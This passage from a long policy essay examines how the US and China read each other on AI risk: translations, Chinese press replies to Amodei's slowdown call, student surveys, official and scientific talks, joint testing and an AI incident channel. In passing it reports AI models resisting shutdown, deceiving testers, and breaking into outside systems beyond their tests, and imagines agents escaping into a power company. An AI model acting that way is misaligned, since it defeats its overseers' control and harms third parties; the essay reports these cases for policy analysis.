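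Agreement among the intermediaries can also mislead, because they use one another's work. In their reading list, the volunteers thank Ding and Oliver Guest for comments and recommend articles by both. Guest wrote the study of CnAISDA with Singer. Lovely quoted Sheehan against the commission in 2024, and Thompson interviewed him about AGI in 2026. If Sheehan misjudged something, the mistake could appear in half a dozen places and look like a consensus. The intermediaries' Chinese sources are often public, so others could check them, but few people both read Chinese and have the time.

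### A story that people can use

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, told Americans that China's "plans, resources and progress" should concern them all. It called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with commercial suppliers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders", so some members came from the kind of company that would benefit from these changes. That gave them little reason to look for evidence against the warning, though it doesn't make the warning false.

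The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* records that the same idea of a race has been used in arguments about antitrust, data privacy and industrial subsidies. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI version of this idea "powerful, yet misleading" and cites a letter from OpenAI to the White House science office as an example.

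People who want cooperation with China also simplify it. According to Foreign Policy's China newsletter (in Personal Learnings' *Foreign Policy Library*), both hawks and doves have reduced China to a "digestible story to get things done". For doves, the story used to be that America had to work with China on climate change. A belief that Beijing shares Western fears of rogue AI could serve the same purpose for those who want a treaty. The newsletter adds that think tanks have lost federal grants and need whatever support they can find, and it describes AI as the latest subject to attract Washington's attention in this way.

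These incentives help explain why corrections have so little effect. Lovely recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence put the Soviet total at four intercontinental missiles, compared with dozens of American ones. By then the claim had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. A senator who exaggerates how little China regulates AI runs even less risk, because hardly any voters have heard of the CAC.

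### Do they simply judge China hostile?

Policymakers can be well informed about Chinese AI and still want to keep it behind America's. Some would say that they know enough about China and don't like what they know, and there is evidence to support them. In his *Written Testimony* to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 16 April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China was taking a different approach to AI from America's. At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), in *Congressional Testimony*, represented the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Mahmood accused China of an illicit campaign to acquire American AI and turn it to authoritarian ends, and cited an estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average.

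Better information would settle whether a Chinese chatbot needs a filing, whether a draft is in force, and what the Politburo meant by 通用人工智能. It could also narrow the disagreement over how long Chinese officials think they have before AI can improve itself. But it wouldn't settle whether a government that censors chatbots should be allowed to lead in such a powerful technology, or how much risk of losing control of AI is worth accepting to prevent that. Two members of Congress who agree on every fact in TC260's framework could still vote differently on chip controls because they disagree on those questions.

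But judgements about hostility also depend on evidence, much of it translated. In Brookings' *Does the United States need a China rethink?*, the scholar Melanie Sisson warns against treating selected quotations from Chinese leaders as "smoking gun" proof of their ambitions. If Xi's remark to Putin turns out to have been mistranslated, anyone who distrusts him mainly because of it should reconsider. The mistranslation would not affect distrust based on what his government has done in Xinjiang or the South China Sea.

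## How well do Chinese officials and experts understand the Western debate?

Chinese officials and state newspapers responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown within two days, and mostly treated it as an attack on China. On 13 September 2026 an editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, called his essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editorial said his true aim was to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. The next day China Daily called the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play". It alleged that the three wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

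Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, was milder. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

The three mainly disputed the Americans' motives, and none said that AI was harmless. The Global Times warned that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control", and China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

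### What the replies get right

Amodei did ask Washington to hold China back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he wanted restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 Anthropic had already barred users in China, and majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, from using its models.

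China Daily compared Amodei's plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". That fairly describes the plan's sequence, which brings China in last.

The Chinese press also suggested financial motives. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion on the stock market, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. One analyst told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". Another thought that audits and safety tests would burden small competitors more than Anthropic.

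Americans have made similar criticisms. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding says that an earlier Anthropic paper "strategically" used a sense of emergency to argue for chip controls.

The Global Times reasonably argued that a company that believed in slowing down would slow down itself, and said that Anthropic hadn't. By the end of November, Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and Altman had said that OpenAI had slowed down too (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Six weeks is short, and both men were describing their own companies, but this is some evidence that the September call wasn't only for show.

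### What they miss

Western warnings about AI are much older than the rivalry with China. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, when China had no AI industry to contain. In May 2023, when Chinese language models were still well behind, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, so the statement doesn't by itself refute the charge of self-interest. But Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor with no frontier laboratory to protect, also signed.

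Chinese scientists also give these warnings, and a wish to contain China can't explain why. Andrew Yao, for example, has warned that AI could eliminate humanity, and he has no reason to want America ahead.

The editorials were also wrong to say that Amodei wanted to leave China out. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". Five days after its editorial, the Global Times reported that he wanted to bring China under similar limits. A Chinese official could still find his terms insulting.

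The worst misreading was of the American argument over whether to slow AI down. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites Chinese experts who thought that the two American camps shared one aim, containing China. Both camps do want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about regulation. Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves, while Amodei wanted outsiders inside the laboratories. In an essay quoted by Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen had used the fear of China to argue against safety regulation. Treating these people as one camp makes it harder to predict what Congress will do about AI.

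The Global Times wasn't consistent about this either. Two days after Qi's article, it quoted David Sacks's complaint of "regulatory capture" as evidence against Amodei, even though the complaint would have been insincere if the American split was only for show.

China Daily also argued that chip controls had failed. Eight months earlier, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu had cited the controls as a constraint and warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia chips, so their pessimism may also have been tactical.

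### The Chinese experts who take the warnings seriously

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* found support for the letter in mainland China and Hong Kong. Huang Tiejun, now chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed it.

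Logogram traces Huang's long-standing interest to a 2015 article in which he was hopeful about a machine "superbrain" that might improve itself, but admitted that "angels or devils" might result. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI, which Logogram describes as similar to Western work in its concerns but often muddled. Huang has since said that it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, but he hasn't withdrawn his support for the pause.

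Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, was worried about existing machines. He said in 2022 that people had already lost control of them, though they had expected this to happen only once machines were about as clever as humans. Zhang is also chief scientist of an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, much as Amodei does.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more such statements, including some by Zeng Yi. However, MIRI, an American institute that studies extinction risk from AI, was looking for encouraging ones.

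Chinese experts can share Western worries about AI without accepting the proposed remedy. On 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and wanted restrictions only on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought evidence and the market should set the pace, and compared AI safety to civil aviation, where strict requirements haven't stopped innovation. Xue Lan was more worried, and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

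Gao's exception could be large. A system that rewrites its own objectives is close to what Amodei fears, and Xue suggests that laboratories can't tell beforehand which systems will do this. If that is true, restricting only those systems would be very hard.

### How chip controls and sanctions affect the reading

By September 2026, Chinese analysts had seen a series of American measures that made any safety proposal from Anthropic look suspicious:

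- The American Entity List had included BAAI, whose chairman had signed the pause letter, since March 2025.
- In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership.
- In May 2026 Anthropic argued that tighter chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, replied that "true high-tech enterprises despise" the suppression of foreign competitors.
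- In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) reports that the ban covered even Anthropic's own employees who weren't American citizens.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, compared the June order to Cold War tactics, even though it applied to all foreigners, not just Chinese citizens. They blamed Washington more than Anthropic, which had taken the models offline worldwide because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

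Several Chinese experts backed the 2023 letter, even though it came five months after the United States imposed sweeping chip controls on China. The letter called for a pause everywhere and proposed no new restrictions on China. Amodei called for a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay, which gave the foreign ministry an easy reason to dismiss both. This suggests that Chinese experts can tolerate a safety proposal from a hostile country more easily if the proposal itself doesn't include hostile measures. But the comparison is rough, because the stakes were lower in 2023 and individual professors were responding rather than a ministry.

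Lifting the controls wouldn't remove every objection. Gao's case for development doesn't depend on the controls, and a government that expects AI to drive its economy would have reason to dislike a slowdown even if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

### What surveys found

In the most useful survey, two researchers affiliated with Peking University questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. They described the results in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan. They translated many questions from American polls by YouGov and the research organisation Rethink Priorities so that readers could compare the Chinese and American answers.

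| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Should the world pause large-scale AI for at least six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | YouGov: 58–61% yes, 19–23% no |
| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | YouGov: 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | Rethink Priorities: 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
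| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | Rethink Priorities: 70% yes, 21% no |

The Chinese students were much less worried about extinction than the American adults, but part of that gap may come from comparing students with adults rather than Chinese people with Americans. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed. The American polls were also about a year older than the Chinese one, and Rethink Priorities got lower estimates of the chance of extinction when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years.

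Respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, which might have made them cautious. But the AI risk they most often chose as their top concern was surveillance, an answer that people trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to give. Sixty-one percent doubted that AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated.

Surveys of the wider public find more optimism about AI in China than in America. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* reports on one such survey, by University College London. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which asked about AI as one of several possible global problems, found young Chinese far less concerned than young Americans.

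Evidence about researchers is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites a 2023 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which most experts had negative attitudes towards developing large language models. The article's other evidence is about waste, so these attitudes may not reflect concern about danger. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China told interviewers that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, but this is one person's impression of social media.

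No survey here asked Chinese officials anything.

### Is it culture?

A popular explanation for why Chinese officials aren't frightened of AI is that they trust the state to shut it down. CNA gives a milder version, in which policymakers see AI as "powerful but governable" through standards, regulation and state oversight. The state has shown that it can delay a chatbot's launch, but stopping a company is easier than stopping a model that has copied itself or that thousands of people have downloaded. The CAC's own framework describes models that resisted shutdown, which suggests that the CAC isn't entirely confident the state could stop one.

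The student survey is weak evidence for the explanation. A large majority of students wanted the government to regulate AI, but so did 82% of Americans in a 2022 poll by Harris and MITRE, and students could want regulation without believing it will work.

Another explanation contrasts Chinese pragmatism with American faith. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, describes America's pursuit of the singularity, the moment when machines surpass people, as a quest for divine enlightenment. That description fits some people in San Francisco, but the broader contrast fits poorly with the goals of DeepSeek and Z.AI, and with the European researchers in the interview study, who were also sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Silicon Valley may be the exception that needs explaining. Di portrays Americans as believers, while the Global Times portrays them as cynics protecting a market. Some Americans could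 be both, but Beijing would need to negotiate differently with believers than with cynics.

Zilan Qian questions whether the polls show simple optimism about AI. In *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk, she describes the 1990s, when state companies laid off more than 24 million workers while the south-east grew rich. Many people concluded that they had to catch each new trend or be left behind. They learned English, then coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for AI courses. Someone who thinks this way will tell a pollster that AI is beneficial but also be frightened of it. Qian's history doesn't prove that today's respondents feel both ways, but she is right that most poll questions couldn't detect it if they did.

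Her explanation is also more about jobs than extinction. The press most often uses cultural explanations to account for what a few dozen officials think about losing control of AI, and that is generally where these explanations are weakest.

### Who knows the other side better?

Chinese experts probably know the Western debate better than Western experts know the Chinese one. Language is the main reason. China made English a core subject in its university entrance exam and began teaching it in primary schools in 2001, while few Americans now study in China. Another reason is that some Chinese experts have spent years in the United States. Zhou Bowen was at IBM there for more than a decade, and Zhang Bo was at the University of Illinois for two years. Logogram says that younger Chinese researchers follow the Western debate on X.

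They also read new Western work quickly. Amodei published an essay on AI policy on 11 June 2026, and within four days a Fudan University centre had published an analysis, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), a Global Times report unfriendly to Anthropic, accurately mentions four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into outside systems without permission. Few American tabloids, if any, are likely to have described TC260's framework in similar detail.

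Some Chinese readings are perceptive too. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes commentators who noticed that when American companies call AI vital to national security to show their own importance, they also strengthen the government's claim to control them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a fairly good example.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a comparison of more than 40 policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge American dangerous-capability tests but haven't systematically adopted them. Chinese accounts of the Western debate can also be selective, even when their writers have read widely. The editorial board of a Beijing journal, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, used Peter Thiel to represent Silicon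 Valley's right-wing capital, much as Americans pick one Chinese plan to represent Beijing.

The evidence about officials is much weaker. Chen Yixin could name Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest cyber models, so his ministry follows American capabilities closely. It is unclear whether he or Guo Jiakun believes that the Americans are sincerely afraid. A spokesman could have read all of Amodei's essay and still called it fearmongering, because that answer suited Beijing ten days before a summit.

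## What have talks achieved, and what would mutual understanding require?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Since then the two governments have taken one clear joint position, on nuclear weapons. Otherwise they have mostly agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious accidents.

### The official talks

The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who later joined Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive to the idea at first, partly because it resented export controls. It agreed to talk after deciding that it had little to lose. The two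 delegations exchanged views on risks and governance but announced no agreement.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A second round of AI talks was due but never happened after Trump took office, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

Britain held its first AI dialogue with China in Beijing on 20 May 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China (2025), the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which included officials from the CAC, the NDRC, and the industry and science ministries. Chris Jones of the Foreign Office led the British side. The Chinese summary said both countries supported "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries, and further exchanges. Britain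 had not published an account when the newsletter appeared, so it is unclear whether anyone raised frontier risks, the subject Britain cares about most. Fourteen months later, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart.

Washington returned to the subject in 2026. The Trump administration had mocked AI safety, but Gewirtz credits Anthropic's Mythos model with showing it that dangerous capabilities already existed. When Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was a protocol to keep "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from getting the most capable models.

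China may see that danger differently. Matt Sheehan suggested to Gewirtz that Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists and more about the United States. Gewirtz called this "a bad take", because the Party under Xi plans for the worst from every direction. If Sheehan is right, Bessent chose a shared threat that Chinese officials don't fear very much.

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. The Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China and the United States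 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The countries would set up an AI Dialogue, hold its next exchange in November, and open a channel for AI incidents.

Each side thought the other had entered the talks out of weakness. Bessent said in May that China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead. These accounts make it easier for both governments to justify the talks at home, but they could also lead each to expect concessions that the other sees no reason to make.

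The American side was also inconsistent. In New York, Bessent called for "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Six days later, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Before the next summit, Bessent told a New York audience that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the public accounts of what they agreed don't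 match.

Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in one television interview the next day. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its own targets, that would violate the first version but not the second.

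Xinhua gave yet another version, reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is a proposal by Xi, not an agreement between the two presidents, and the quoted words don't mention the military. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

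VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. An American officer relying on Bessent would think China had accepted a limit on autonomous weapons, while a Chinese officer relying on Xinhua would think the presidents had discussed AI safety in general. This could happen without anyone lying, and Xi may have agreed to more in private than Beijing wanted to publish. But if the Pentagon later complained about a Chinese drone, neither government would have a written agreement to cite.

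Even if the two governments agreed on a text, they would still have to settle what it means in practice. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has said which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the subject still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. If the two sides worked through a dozen such scenarios together, they would quickly find out whether they mean the same thing by "human involvement".

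The Lima statement is a better model than "strategic stability" because it covers one decision about one kind of weapon, and Chinese and American accounts describe it in nearly the same words. The two countries adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in May to describe their whole relationship, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define it differently. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for it.

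### What the scientists agreed

Scientists have been more specific, mostly in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their first statement, from Ditchley in England in 2023, called for coordinated action on AI risks. The second, from Beijing in 2024, named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators.

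The Shanghai statement, which does not bind companies or states, followed in July 2025. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify.

The dialogues may still have had some influence. TC260's first framework, released six months after the Beijing statement, warned that future AI might copy itself, and the 2026 version added deception of evaluators. Shanghai AI Laboratory built its own risk framework around red lines. But by 2026 models had begun to deceive their testers, so TC260 could have learned about the problem from news reports. The clearer benefit is that scientists who advise Chinese and Western ministries have already argued with each other over how to word these dangers.

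### What 44 documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic search for common ground. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and technical papers on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged passages by the risk or governance method discussed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap between the Chinese and American documents on each topic and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

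| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; systems that fail in unusual conditions or that nobody can explain | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
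| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The overlap is strongest on subjects few people would dispute. On dangerous capabilities, the same words often have different meanings. CAICT tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but listed this under "content security", near gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the question was how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find online.

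The sample is also lopsided. About 85% of the American quotations come from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations come from companies. So the study often compares what the White House wanted with what Alibaba or Tencent wrote. It also includes two scholars' draft laws, which no ministry had adopted. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that a topic with common ground isn't necessarily the most useful one to discuss.

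They recommend different forums for different topics. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and how to keep models with those capabilities from criminals and terrorists. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of ordinary commercial products. Chinese companies could join the industry coalition that develops labels for the origin of images and video, or hold parallel talks with it. Cooperation on labels looks more practical now than when they proposed it, because Chinese platforms must already attach hidden labels to AI-generated files, and a common format would let Western platforms read them. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the scientists' dialogues, so the paper's call for more of them is unsurprising, but its suggestions are modest.

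### Shared words and better readers

A shared glossary would be the easiest improvement. For *anquan*, it could give both English meanings, "safety" and "security", with an example of each from an official text, and note which Chinese bodies tend to use which meaning. There is a precedent in arms control, where committees of American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008.

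The need has grown since September 2026, when the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list of results from the same summit uses "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but most researchers in both countries use it only for machines that outperform people at nearly everything, which do not exist yet. A Chinese lawyer could therefore read a promise about "super intelligence" as covering no existing system.

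Glossaries carry a risk too. Diplomats could settle on a vague definition that both governments can sign, which would make their disagreement harder to see. Scholars would probably write a more honest glossary, since they could simply record that a term has two meanings.

A public translation service would fix more, but it would also cost more. Members of Congress have proposed one for years. To prevent the most common errors, it would have to state above each text who issued it, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether a later version has replaced it. Readers could then see that a draft written by scholars is not a bill. The service would need permanent staff, because an archive that stopped updating after two years would itself become a source of outdated claims. It would also have to choose what to translate, and a government office might prefer alarming texts. Publishing the selection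 rules and translating whole series, such as every CAC measure, would limit that bias. The service still wouldn't help with standards that China doesn't put online.

Teaching more officials Chinese is slower and more expensive. Someone who starts now will be useful in the 2030s, and the shortage of experts will get worse before then. Fluency would let a negotiator notice during a meeting that two versions of a sentence differ, though it would not settle disputes like the one over Xi's remark to Putin.

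Governments could improve their delegations much sooner. The officials named in reports on the New York talks were economic negotiators, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that Bessent leads for Washington on China generally. The British talks received less coverage, but four of the Chinese bodies that make or apply AI policy attended. If someone from the CAC and someone from an American testing centre took part in talks, the two sides would be more likely to notice when they use "evaluation" to mean different things.

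### Could the two countries test models together?

Sheehan has low expectations of a grand bargain and would focus instead on working-level talks about how to test models for severe risks. He thinks Chinese laboratories do far less of this testing than American ones, partly because they already put so much effort into complying with government rules. He argues that better Chinese testing would make Americans safer because Chinese models are good enough to do damage.

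The main objection to such talks is that they leak know-how, and Sheehan takes it seriously. A test of hacking skill consists of tasks and a way to score the answers, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack better. People who work on testing disagree about how large this danger is. Sheehan proposes sharing relatively high-level information about how testers look for each risk. The test questions could stay private, which would also stop developers from preparing for them.

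Much of the testing method is already public. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Britain's testing software and American question sets, so discussing how to run them would reveal little. The risk is greater with unpublished techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow cooperated during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. That shows rivals can share safety methods, but a better test might make a model more capable, a risk that doesn't arise with better locks on warheads.

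Safety institutes could also exchange staff. British or American testers could spend a few weeks with a member of CnAISDA, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, and both teams could run the same published test on the same open-weight model. If their scores differed, they would learn something about their methods without seeing anyone's secrets. The visits would cost little, but the legal risk would be significant, at least for Americans, because nobody is sure when a technical conversation with a blacklisted institution counts as an export. The other country's spies might also try to recruit visiting testers, which is a reason to keep the testers away from unreleased models.

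Mutual recognition would go further, with each country accepting the other's test results. Zhou Bowen has called for exploring it at TC260, and it would save companies from testing the same product twice. But it can't cover everything, because no model could satisfy both countries on political content. The American government has marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating Communist Party narratives, and the Chinese standard penalizes chatbots for contradicting some of them. Recognition would have to start with a few dangers that both sides describe in similar terms, such as help with cyberattacks, and regulators would still want to repeat some of those tests.

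### A channel for accidents

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 summits, and AI incidents that summer gave both countries reasons to want one. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations, and Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also exceeded the limits of their tests.

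If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia and suspect an attack by the American government. With a working channel between the two governments, Washington could tell Beijing within hours that the agents had escaped, explain which systems they were using, and help block them. Without one, Beijing might retaliate before it learned what had happened.

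This depends on who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, which neither government has explained publicly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments also need to hear about accidents before they can report them. TC260's guide to grading AI incidents leaves out loss of control, the kind of accident that matters here, so a Chinese company that had one might find no category for it.

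An emergency channel also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Sheehan had this or a similar problem in mind when he doubted that either side would call the other as soon as something went wrong. Sending an alert is embarrassing, and it shows a rival where a company's defences failed. A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as a test that had escaped.

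Practice would help with most of this. The two countries could agree on a short form for reporting which system is involved, what it has reached, whether it is still running and how to stop it. They could then send each other test messages every month. False alerts would still be possible, but the receiving side could check the technical details in the form.

### Promises that outsiders can check

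David Sacks objects that America neither trusts China nor has a way to verify its promises. This objection is strong against some agreements, but it is weakest against those on open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and test whether it helps with cyberattacks, so a Chinese promise about the safeguards on released models would be easy to check.

Unreleased models are much harder to check. To know what a laboratory is training, an inspector would need access to its computers and staff, as Amodei proposes for American companies. Chinese inspectors would presumably want the same access in California. Trump has ruled out opening up, and either side's inspectors could learn trade secrets along with safety information. Each government could instead inspect its own laboratories using agreed tests and exchange summaries, which would be less intrusive but would require each to trust the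 other's inspectors. A ban on autonomous military decisions would be harder still to verify, because the same drone can work with or without a person approving each strike.

Some useful steps don't depend on verification. A country that tests its models better is safer even if its rival cheats, and a truthful warning about escaped agents helps whoever receives it. This is the best reply to the claim that talks are pointless without trust. A mutual slowdown would still need verification, because the side that keeps its word could lose its lead to the side that doesn't.

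### Do talks just provide cover?

Another worry is that governments use talks to look responsible while changing nothing. In Gewirtz's account of 2024, Beijing agreed to talk once it saw that it would give up little by talking. Washington can also use talks this way. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, under a rule that Bessent's Treasury helped write, according to Mint. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder which of these actions and statements reflected American policy.

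Defenders of talks mostly answer that small, regular contacts are worth having before an emergency. The German Marshall Fund argued in September that low expectations should not mean no expectations. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that working-level contacts could do more than friendship between the two presidents to make stability between the countries last (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such contacts matter more now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress in November, because Trump may find it harder to deliver what he promises Xi.

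This answer is persuasive only if the contacts produce something outsiders can see. After each round, both governments could publish the same text in both languages, including the date of the next round and the office responsible. If the AI Dialogue has met several times by the end of 2027 without a published test method or a single practice alert, the critics will have been right.

### The climate parallel

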